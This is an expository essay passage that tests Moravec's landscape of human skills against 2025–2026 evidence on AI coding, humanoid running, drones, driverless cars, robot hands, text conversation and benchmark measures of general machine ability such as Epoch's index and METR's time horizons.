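A contest problem comes with a precise description and a set of tests, while most software work involves changing a large program that other people have to maintain. In October 2026 Cognition, a company that makes AI coding agents, launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI's changes. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in its comparison. Maintainers also reject many changes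 written by people, so this score doesn't mean the model has half of a professional's ability. Without a human score on the same tasks, it is impossible to say who is ahead.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar limitation. It compares models with one another and not with people, so it is a good measure of how fast models are improving but doesn't show which human skills they have overtaken. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, up from 169, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly the same. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain represents about four months of ordinary progress.

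### Whether the order fits

Machines overtook people at arithmetic decades before chess and theorem proving, which fits Moravec's map. But Moravec placed chess and theorem proving side by side in the foothills, and machines passed the best chess players at least twenty years before they passed the best mathematicians. The mismatch arises partly because "theorem proving" covers an enormous range of difficulty, from EQP's algebra problem to the Riemann hypothesis. Moravec took a success near the easier end of that range as a sign that machines had caught up with people across all of it.

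Programming fits Moravec's landscape reasonably well. It is a recent skill that takes years to learn and that relatively few people have, so it belongs somewhere near theorem proving. Machines reached the top of contest programming about a year before they began solving famous open problems in large numbers.

Writing fits Moravec's map less well. Most adults can write a passable letter, while only a few thousand people can do original research in number theory, so machines should have overtaken the number theorists first. But chatbots were writing good letters by 2022, when they still made mistakes in grade-school arithmetic. Erdil's point about data explains this reversal better, since the internet holds far more ordinary prose than proofs. The skills also turned out to depend on one another, which a landscape of separate heights can't represent. The machines that proved the theorems of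 2026 were language models, which could learn advanced mathematics from papers and textbooks only because they had first learned to read.

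## Movement, handling objects and social interaction

Moravec expected machines to match humans last in locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, and he had seen how badly robots handled objects. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers whose reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. Moravec recalled that the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By late 2026, robots could outrun anybody on a flat course, but they were still slow and unreliable with their hands. Machines had also become very good at social interaction through text.

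### Running

Moravec thought the first general-purpose robots, due between 2000 and 2010, would roll on wheels because legs consumed too much power. Legged robots were racing by 2025, but not well. Only six teams finished Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids that year, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide the robots throughout. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, also in 2025, the winner of the 400 meters needed 88 seconds, about twice the human record.

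A year later, a robot named Flash navigated the half-marathon by itself and beat the human record by almost seven minutes. At the second Games, in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra beat the men's records at three shorter distances. Tiangong Ultra's times in the table come from People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026).

| Distance | Best robot, 2026 | Men's record | Robot's average speed | Man's average speed |
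|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 22 s | 3 min 26 s | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s | 7.0 m/s | 6.1 m/s |

People run much slower over 1,500 meters than over 400, but Tiangong Ultra didn't slow down. Motors don't tire the way muscles do, so the races partly compare motors with muscles rather than skill at controlling a body. An engineer at the center that built Tiangong Ultra gave much of the credit to stronger joints and better batteries. Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that the phone maker Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimeters before the Games. But a two-legged machine gets harder to balance and control as it speeds up, so the races also test the skill Moravec had in mind.

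The winning robot had trouble stopping. The day before its 8.64-second run, it finished in 8.86 seconds, hit a padded barrier and fell over with sparks flying from its waist. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) quotes the roboticist Dennis Hong, who was impressed by the speed but thought it more important whether robots could stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and carry on after a mistake.

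The winner of the obstacle race took 4 minutes and 11 seconds to cover 400 meters, Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*. That is about the speed of a brisk walk, and more than six times as long as Tiangong Ultra took on a flat track. The obstacle races were the only track events in which the rules did not require robots to run autonomously. Without a human time for the same course, it is hard to say how far behind people the robots were, but results on a flat track clearly make them look more capable than they are.

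Moravec's worry about power seems out of date, at least for four-legged robots. Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* that a robot dog ran a marathon in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on one battery charge.

Machines have therefore overtaken even the best human runners on a flat, known course, but they may not have overtaken people at walking through a cluttered house, which nearly everyone can do. In chess, by contrast, machines beat ordinary players decades before they beat the champion.

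### Racing drones

Drone racing requires faster control than running does. Human pilots steer drones through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from an onboard camera. In 2016, at the first competition for drones that fly themselves, the top speed was 0.6 meters per second, slower than walking pace. In 2022 a drone called Swift beat champions in a laboratory at speeds of up to 22 meters per second, but its developers had used a motion-tracking system to train it.

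The organizers of an April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi banned such systems. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the drone that won. It had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and it had to fly two laps of an indoor course with 11 gates, each 1.5 meters wide. One neural network found the gates in the camera image. A second, with only three layers of 64 neurons, set the motor commands 500 times a second. The team trained the second network in simulation, randomly varying the simulated drone's properties so that the network would cope with a real one.

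The drone reached 100 kilometers per hour and knocked out three human world champions in a row. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls this the first time an AI-controlled drone beat a human pilot in an international competition. But the published results give no finishing times for the three champions in their heats against the drone, and none for the drone in the final. Its semifinal time of 16.59 seconds is better evidence, because it was more than two seconds faster than any time a human pilot recorded in the other heats.

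The faster networks were less reliable. The team's most reliable network completed 88 percent of its 43 flights but was about seven seconds slower than the fastest. The drone finished third in a race against three other autonomous drones because it had no way to avoid them. Driverless racing cars, which pose a similar problem of control at the limit of performance, were still a few seconds slower than human drivers in September 2026, according to *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026).

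### Driverless cars

Ordinary driving is slower than racing but much less predictable. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
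| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over that distance, average drivers would have had about 1,023 crashes with an injury, and Waymo's cars had about 182, including those that were someone else's fault. The largest reduction was at intersections, where the cars had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, from an expected 169 to 88, and these made up nearly half of the cars' injury crashes.

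The comparison adjusts the human crash rate upward because an estimated 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. The serious-injury figure is not adjusted this way, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Austin was the exception, with Waymo crashing at a higher rate than human drivers. Waymo's own newer data show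 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they count a different kind of crash over a different period.

None of this covers freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its human benchmark. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025 and by late 2026 had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. This was the second such pause of the year, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Similar incidents had led to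 the first, in May, and the company's fixes hadn't worked.

Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, and the cars may well be safer than people on freeways too. But a human driver who has never seen patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow traffic will usually work out what the officers want. That is partly a social skill, and it matters most in the unusual situations that training data rarely contain.

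Waymo's cars are thus better than the average driver at avoiding injuries on city streets. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the figures don't show that the cars beat a careful professional. The cars also drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), and remote staff can help when a car gets stuck. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that for this reason he calls the cars "highly automated" rather than autonomous.

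### Handling objects

The 2026 Games tested robots' hands as well as their legs. Robots restocked shelves, fed parts into an engine assembly line and plugged in electric cars. In a separate competition for robot hands, they weighed powder, opened lids and picked up beans with tweezers. The published results for these events rarely include how long a person would have needed.

In a rough comparison, the winner of a power-tool event put in 18 screws in five minutes without human help, or about one every 17 seconds, while an experienced assembly worker needs only a few seconds per screw. In the 21 events based on real jobs, the rules let a person operate the robot remotely for half the credit. Remote control matters in any robot demonstration because a robot that folds a shirt well this way has shown that its hands are good enough, but the operator supplied the skill.

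Table tennis has provided a more direct comparison with people. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), David D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a robot arm play 29 people it had never faced. It won 13 of the matches, beating all the beginners and 55 percent of the intermediate players but none of the advanced ones. That result is two years old, so it is best taken as a minimum for what robots can do now. Table tennis joined the Beijing program in 2026, and at the opening ceremony a humanoid played tennis against the former professional Zheng Jie, fell over and got up to continue. The match was an exhibition, so it doesn't show which of them would have won a serious one.

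Sports equipment is standardized, but every home has different cupboards, cups and clutter, so a useful household robot has to cope with ones it has never seen. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, tested this ability in April 2025 with a model called π0.5. The company trained it on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. Robots using the model then cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data, often successfully but not reliably. In a related experiment, the model improved as the number of training homes grew. With about 100 homes, it did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home.

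This suggests that unfamiliar homes are not a fundamental obstacle, but reliability may be a harder problem. In November 2025 the company let its robots learn from their own attempts as well as from demonstrations. This roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso. These gains are encouraging, but gains that large are possible only when robots fail often to begin with.

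Longer chores remained difficult even in simulation. The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 simulated household activities, earned 26 percent of the available credit. During the 2026 Games, People's Daily described housekeeping and caregiving robots as still "in the pilot and validation phase".

### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner and once directed MIT's AI laboratory, thinks most companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that they hope to train the robots mainly on videos of people at work, which leave out what the hands feel.

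The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. After a researcher numbed her fingertips, she took almost four times as long, although she could see the match as well as before.

Brooks's second point is that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had already worked out how to record each signal and put it into a convenient form. They had spent a century on recording sound, for instance. Nobody has a comparable method of recording touch, so Brooks doubts that simply collecting more video will produce dexterity.

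Researchers who train robots had a practical answer before his essay appeared. In 2023 Tony Zhao, Vikash Kumar, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn built a pair of cheap robot arms with cameras but no touch sensors. After a person demonstrated each task by remote control for about ten minutes, the robot learned to open a small plastic cup and slot in a battery, succeeding 80 to 90 percent of the time. Surgeons also operated for years with robotic instruments that gave them almost no sense of touch. Vision can evidently replace touch in many delicate tasks, at least when the camera has a clear view.

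Brooks's argument is stronger where a camera can't see. People find keys at the bottom of a bag by touch, and button a shirt when their fingers hide the button. The argument also seems strong for slippery or fragile things, where a hand has to tighten its grip before any movement is visible. But the woman with numbed fingers still managed to light the match, and the need for touch is a reason to add touch sensors and collect the data, which may be slow and expensive but isn't impossible.

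Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees that data are scarce but offers a different remedy. In a 2025 article for *Science Robotics*, he estimated that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He recommends using conventional engineering to build robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data while they work, roughly as driverless cars did.

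### Why hands lag behind

Goldberg's estimate shows how little data robots have. AgiLink, a company that makes robot hands, told People's Daily that it had collected more than 50,000 hours of real-world data, or about six years. The dataset released after the Games contains about 2,500 hours, or 15 weeks. The internet supplied language models with thousands of times as much text because people had already written it for other reasons, but they had no reason to record the forces in their fingers while washing dishes.

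Simulation can fill the gap for running and flying, which is largely why those skills advanced so quickly. A drone touches only air, and a running robot's foot meets a hard floor similarly at each step. Simulating a hand in a laundry basket is much harder. Cloth folds in many ways, and a tiny error in the simulated friction between finger and fabric can change whether a sock stays in the hand or falls out. A program that practices in a slightly wrong simulation can learn movements that fail in the real world.

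Robots also have to act in time. At top speed the racing drone travels about 28 meters per second, and the hall is only slightly wider than that. A chatbot can take a minute to answer, but the drone needs a new command every two thousandths of a second. Its control network is tiny to keep up with this rate, and a tiny network is enough because the drone has only one task. A household robot needs both fast reactions and broad knowledge of the world, but the large models that hold this knowledge are slow.

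Cost widens the gap between software and robot hands, because a company can copy a trained model almost for free but must build every hand. Robots also break things. A wrong move in a chess program's practice game does no damage, and a chatbot's bad sentence usually does little harm, but a robot that failed as often as the dependable racing drone would drop about one plate in nine. Even rare errors add up over long chores. A robot that does each step correctly 99 percent of the time will get through 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time.

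Height in Moravec's landscape means how good people are at a skill, so handling objects should stand higher than running. People are mediocre runners, and dogs, horses and ostriches all outrun the fastest sprinters, but no other animal comes close to people at using its hands. Machines reached running before handling objects, as the landscape predicts, even though Moravec's evolutionary explanation might seem to predict the reverse, since animals were running long before primates had skillful hands.

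### Conversation by text

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test with 284 participants in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge messaged a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person.

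Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean they couldn't tell the difference. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, so they weren't just guessing. GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent when it was instructed to play a young, rather shy internet user, but only 36 percent without that role.

The 73 percent measures how well the model matched the judges' idea of a person typing, since a machine can't be more human than a human. The conversations were also short, at five minutes. But the test shows that ordinary people could no longer recognize a machine in a casual exchange of messages, which is a large part of what Turing asked for.

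Machines have also done well at writing replies that people find empathetic, which is a different skill from sounding human. In a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from an internet forum and compared doctors' replies with ChatGPT's. Health professionals who didn't know the source rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, but fewer than 5 percent of the doctors'. The comparison was unfair to the doctors, who were volunteers and wrote about 50 words per reply, while ChatGPT wrote about 200. Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht (2025) ran a harder test, in which the human writers included trained crisis-line workers. Readers still found the AI's replies more compassionate, even when they knew which ones it had written.

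Machines can also be more persuasive than people. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 percent of the cases where one side did better. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a person. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders steer people toward right or wrong answers on a quiz, and paid the human persuaders for success. People followed Claude's advice about 68 percent of the time and the human persuaders' advice 60 percent of the time.

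The gap was wider on tests of emotional understanding. Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests, which ask, for example, what someone in a described situation probably feels or should do about it. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. The questions are multiple-choice and already describe the details that matter, while in real life noticing those details is often the hard part.

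The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones are unlikely to be worse. Together, the studies are good evidence that machines now match or surpass typical people, and sometimes trained ones, in short, written social exchanges.

### Voices, rooms and long acquaintance

Social interaction is harder for machines when it goes beyond text, but adding only a voice makes it surprisingly little harder. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) played people recordings of real voices and AI imitations of them. Listeners thought the imitation and the original were the same person about 80 percent of the time, and they recognized a voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time. However, a recording is an easier test for a machine than a live call, which includes interruptions and pauses.

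Watching people is harder for machines. Kathy Garcia, Leyla Isik and colleagues (2025) tested how well more than 350 AI models could predict human viewers' judgments of three-second clips of people, such as whether two people in a clip were communicating. None of the models fully matched the viewers. Language models that read short captions of the clips came closer than models that watched the video. The difficulty therefore seems to lie less in social knowledge than in recognizing social cues in a moving scene. A robot at a dinner table would have to interpret such cues continuously while also controlling its own face, posture and distance from the other guests.

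Relationships require social interaction to be sustained over time. In a trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025), 210 adults with mental health problems either used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or were put on a waiting list. Among users with symptoms of depression, those symptoms fell by about half, and users reported a bond with the chatbot similar to the one patients report with human therapists. But the trial didn't compare Therabot with human therapists, so it doesn't show that a chatbot does as well as they do.

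Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. This doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, since lonely people may have used it more. The study was also short. Fluent chatbots have existed only since about 2022, so nobody has been able to study a twenty-year friendship with one.

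Trust depends partly on who is speaking. In nine studies with over 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written replies but told some of them that a person was the author. People found the same words more empathetic when they believed a human had written them. Better writing can't remove this difference. A friend's sympathy is valuable partly because the friend has limited time and chose to give it, and a machine that answers everyone at once can't imitate that without lying.

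### Several peaks of different heights

Social interaction, which Moravec drew as a single peak, involves several skills that differ in how hard they are for machines. Writing a kind or convincing message is fairly easy, and judging the mood of a room is much harder. Keeping someone's trust for years may not fit on a scale of difficulty, since it depends on what the other person believes about the machine.

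Machines matched people in written conversation before they matched them in physical skills. By early 2025 they were passing for people in text, while most humanoid robots couldn't finish a half-marathon. Humanoids beat human runners in 2026 but still hadn't matched human hands. Machines could also hold a convincing conversation before they could outdo the best mathematicians. That fits Moravec's ordering less well, because he placed social interaction on the peaks and mathematics in the foothills.

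Moravec could have anticipated this from his own theory. If social instincts are much more recent than seeing and moving, and writing is more recent still, then social interaction should have been lower than the other two peaks. The social skills that machines lack are now mostly those that require eyes and a body, and on Moravec's account these depend on the oldest abilities.

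## Whether machine ability rises evenly across tasks

Moravec placed both conversation and handling objects among the peaks of his landscape, but machines have mastered typed conversation and still struggle with laundry. Either the peaks differ in height, or machine ability, which he pictured as rising water, is not level across tasks. Moravec inferred that it is level from the universality of computers, whose potential, he wrote, "extends uniformly over a boundless expanse of tasks".

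A computer that can run any program still needs far more time and memory for some than for others. It can sort a million names with about 20 million comparisons, but finding the shortest route through 60 cities by checking every route would mean checking almost 10⁸⁰ of them. Being able to run any program also doesn't guarantee that anybody has written the one needed. Moravec noted that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of a machine built for a single task.

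The argument that universality makes ability even would also apply to people. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow any program, and Alan Turing had human clerks in mind when he described the first universal machine in 1936. If the argument were right, people would be equally good at everything, and Moravec's landscape would be flat. Moravec could reply that people do most things with specialized circuits in the brain and are universal only when they calculate by hand, which is very slow. But a trained neural network is also specialized, by the examples it learned from, even though the computer running it is universal. So we have to measure whether machine ability rises evenly across tasks.

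### One water level as a formula

The simplest way to make level water precise is to give each machine one number, θ, for its water level, and each task one number, *b*, for its height:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

This is the curve Kordi and colleagues fitted to exam questions, with the water level in place of ability. A machine one unit above a task's height succeeds 73 percent of the time, and a machine three units above it succeeds 95 percent of the time. The difference θ − *b* is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

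If a single ability level θ covered all tasks, a machine that beat another at any task would beat it at every task. All machines would find the same tasks hard, and an improvement would raise the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. Specialized machines don't behave this way. AlphaGo was much better than a pocket calculator at Go but couldn't multiply. A single ability level became plausible only with language models, because the same system attempts thousands of different tasks.

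Researchers can estimate *b* in the formula from machines' own results, as Epoch AI has done. This follows Tegmark's definition of height, but the formula may then fit well even if the order of the tasks has nothing to do with people. To test Moravec's version, researchers have to take *b* from people. METR and a group at MIT have done something closer to this, using the time a task takes a person as its height.

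### How much one number explains

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a working version of the formula. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its statistical method, which places models on a single scale even if they never took the same tests. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's score from its index value. Some curves are much steeper than others, which is a small departure from the simplest formula. The same rise in the index can therefore take models from failing to passing one benchmark while barely changing their scores on another.

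If machine ability lies on a single scale, different benchmarks should rank models in the same order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Those figures probably overstate how closely abilities are correlated. Some benchmarks cover models from several years, and a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children aged 3 to 15 because both increase with age. A fairer test would compare models released within a few months of one another, but that leaves few models to compare.

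Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first sum captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics test, so it works as a general score.

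Half is close to the usual figure for people. When psychologists give a large group a varied set of mental tests, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation. By this measure, language models have about as much of a general ability as people do. Moravec considered people's abilities very uneven, which is compatible with this result because the analysis compares test-takers with one another. It shows that a model that is better than others at one task tends to be better at other tasks too, but it can't show that any model is equally good at everything.

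The second component was much weaker than the first and barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents, for example by operating a computer, and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognized this pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this hadn't also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

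Epoch AI uses this to separate two explanations for the general score. A single ability may underlie all the others, so that a company which improves it makes its model better at everything. Or many unrelated abilities may rise together because customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. The leaning toward agents is slight evidence for the second explanation, and so is the money companies spend on training data for particular industries.

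Whether machines have one underlying ability or many separate ones matters for skills that nobody is paying to improve. A single ability would eventually bring machines to human level at these skills anyway, but if the abilities are separate, that wouldn't happen until some company decided to work on them, however easy or hard they were.

Other researchers disagree on the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses of language models from 2023. One found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), and the other found only one. The blog argues that such an analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one. The benchmarks in Epoch's analysis are all taken on a computer, so they can't show whether machines' ability to walk or pick up a cup rises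 with their other abilities.

### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks tasks by how long they take people. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's duration. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the duration. The agent's time horizon is the duration at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

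METR (2026) reports that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Individual measurements are much less certain than this trend. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks. People need eight hours or longer for 31 of them, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

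Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that they were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. People can make coffee with little thought but need years of training to write software, so Moravec would have predicted the direction of this gap.

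The 40- to 100-fold gap equals a delay of about three to four years, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings at seven months each. METR found similar exponential trends in several domains, at different absolute levels. Machine ability may therefore be rising at a roughly even pace across tasks, while remaining much lower in some than in others.

Even within software, tasks that take people the same amount of time vary a lot in difficulty for a machine. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. The smooth curve relating success to task length is therefore an average over tasks that the model can do and tasks that it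 can't.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in ability can take a model across the flat range, which would look like a sudden acceleration.

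METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Each comes with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. In a set of paid freelance programming jobs that OpenAI tested, the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work. METR has no explanation for this. The steep relationship between duration and success may therefore hold only on particular tests, even within programming.

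### Rising tides and crashing waves

The steepness of the success curve determines how workers experience progress. On a steep curve, a model does nearly all short tasks and almost no long ones, and an improvement suddenly lets it do tasks of a certain length. On a flat curve, the model does somewhat worse on long tasks than on short ones, and an improvement raises its chances on all of them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls the first pattern a crashing wave and the second a rising tide. The study, from MIT's FutureTech group, is the broadest attempt so far to find out which pattern describes ordinary office work.

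The study started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET and kept the 11,768 (63 percent) that a language model could speed up by at least 10 percent, according to GPT-4. This removed purely physical work. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, about 150 words long, with all the information needed to complete it. The study's first wave covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Each example was answered in up to 700 words by five language models from a set of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025.

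The judges were Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They estimated how long the task would take a person and scored each answer from 1 to 9, without being told that a machine had written it. A score of 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. The researchers replaced about 43 percent of the responses because of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar problems, and ended up with 60,845 ratings.

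Across all the models, 60 percent of the answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. The log-odds of an acceptable answer fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task duration. Near the average success rate, that is a drop of 6.6 percentage points between, for example, a one-hour task and a ten-hour task. Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to METR's data and found a log-odds drop of 1.08, four times as steep.

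The table shows the effect of an improvement that adds 1 to the log-odds of success at every task duration. The first row uses the MIT curve. The other two assume 50 percent success at 100 minutes, one with METR's slope and one with a hypothetical slope steep enough to produce a crashing wave.

| Fall in log-odds per tenfold duration | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (MIT) | 68% → 85% | 62% → 81% | 55% → 77% |
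| 1.08 (METR's data) | 75% → 89% | 50% → 73% | 25% → 48% |
| 3 (imaginary) | 95% → 98% | 50% → 73% | 5% → 12% |

On the MIT curve, every task gains about 20 points. On the steepest curve, the 100-minute tasks gain 23 points, but success was already nearly certain on the short tasks and remains very unlikely on the long ones. METR's slope produces large gains at all three durations, so it looks more like a tide than a wave. However, combining models of very different ability flattens a curve, so any single model in METR's data may have a slope steeper than 1.08.

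Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length. The slope was 0.27 for the leading models of 2023 and 2024 and 0.28 for those of 2025, as the one-level formula predicts when the water rises. But bigger models had their largest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks, with a slope of 0.32 for the bigger models and 0.23 for the smaller ones. How evenly ability rises may therefore depend on whether the gain comes from newer models or bigger ones. Mertens and colleagues suggest that doing long tasks well may require extra training in how to combine the parts.

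The leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person 1.5 hours rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of all lengths, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If this pace continues, by 2030 models will produce acceptable answers to most of the tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time, and answers at least as good as an average worker's 85 to 96 percent of the time. Mertens and colleagues consider these projections an upper limit, because companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power so quickly.

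In the same data, the duration of the tasks models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with every seven months in METR's data. But success rates here fall so slowly as tasks get longer that a doubling requires only 0.08 more log-odds, enough to raise a success rate from 60 to 62 percent. With METR's steeper slope, the success rate would have to rise from 60 to about 67 percent. For this reason, the two doubling times aren't directly comparable, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

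### Why the two curves differ

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their slope differed from METR's. METR's data include very easy tasks that take seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones only reduced METR's slope to 0.99. Workers' guesses about how long tasks take are surely inaccurate, which would flatten the curve, but typical guesses would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. The researchers think the nature of the tasks matters more.

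A simple model shows how task length could matter more in some kinds of work than in others. In the model, a task contains a chain of steps that depend on one another, and the machine fails at its first fatal mistake. If longer tasks have much longer chains, its success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. Long programs often have such chains, since one wrong line can stop a program from running. The sections of a long marketing plan barely depend on each other, so a weak paragraph in one doesn't ruin the rest.

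This is plausible, but the study's design may also have flattened the curve. A project that takes a person a week is hard to describe in 150 words and harder to deliver in 700, so the judges may have been rating a sensible outline of the work rather than the work itself. An outline of a long project isn't much harder to write than an outline of a short one. The judges also couldn't run or check most answers, whereas a program can test the results of METR's tasks. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have hurt long tasks more and so made the curve steeper, but this is true only if the judges noticed what was missing.

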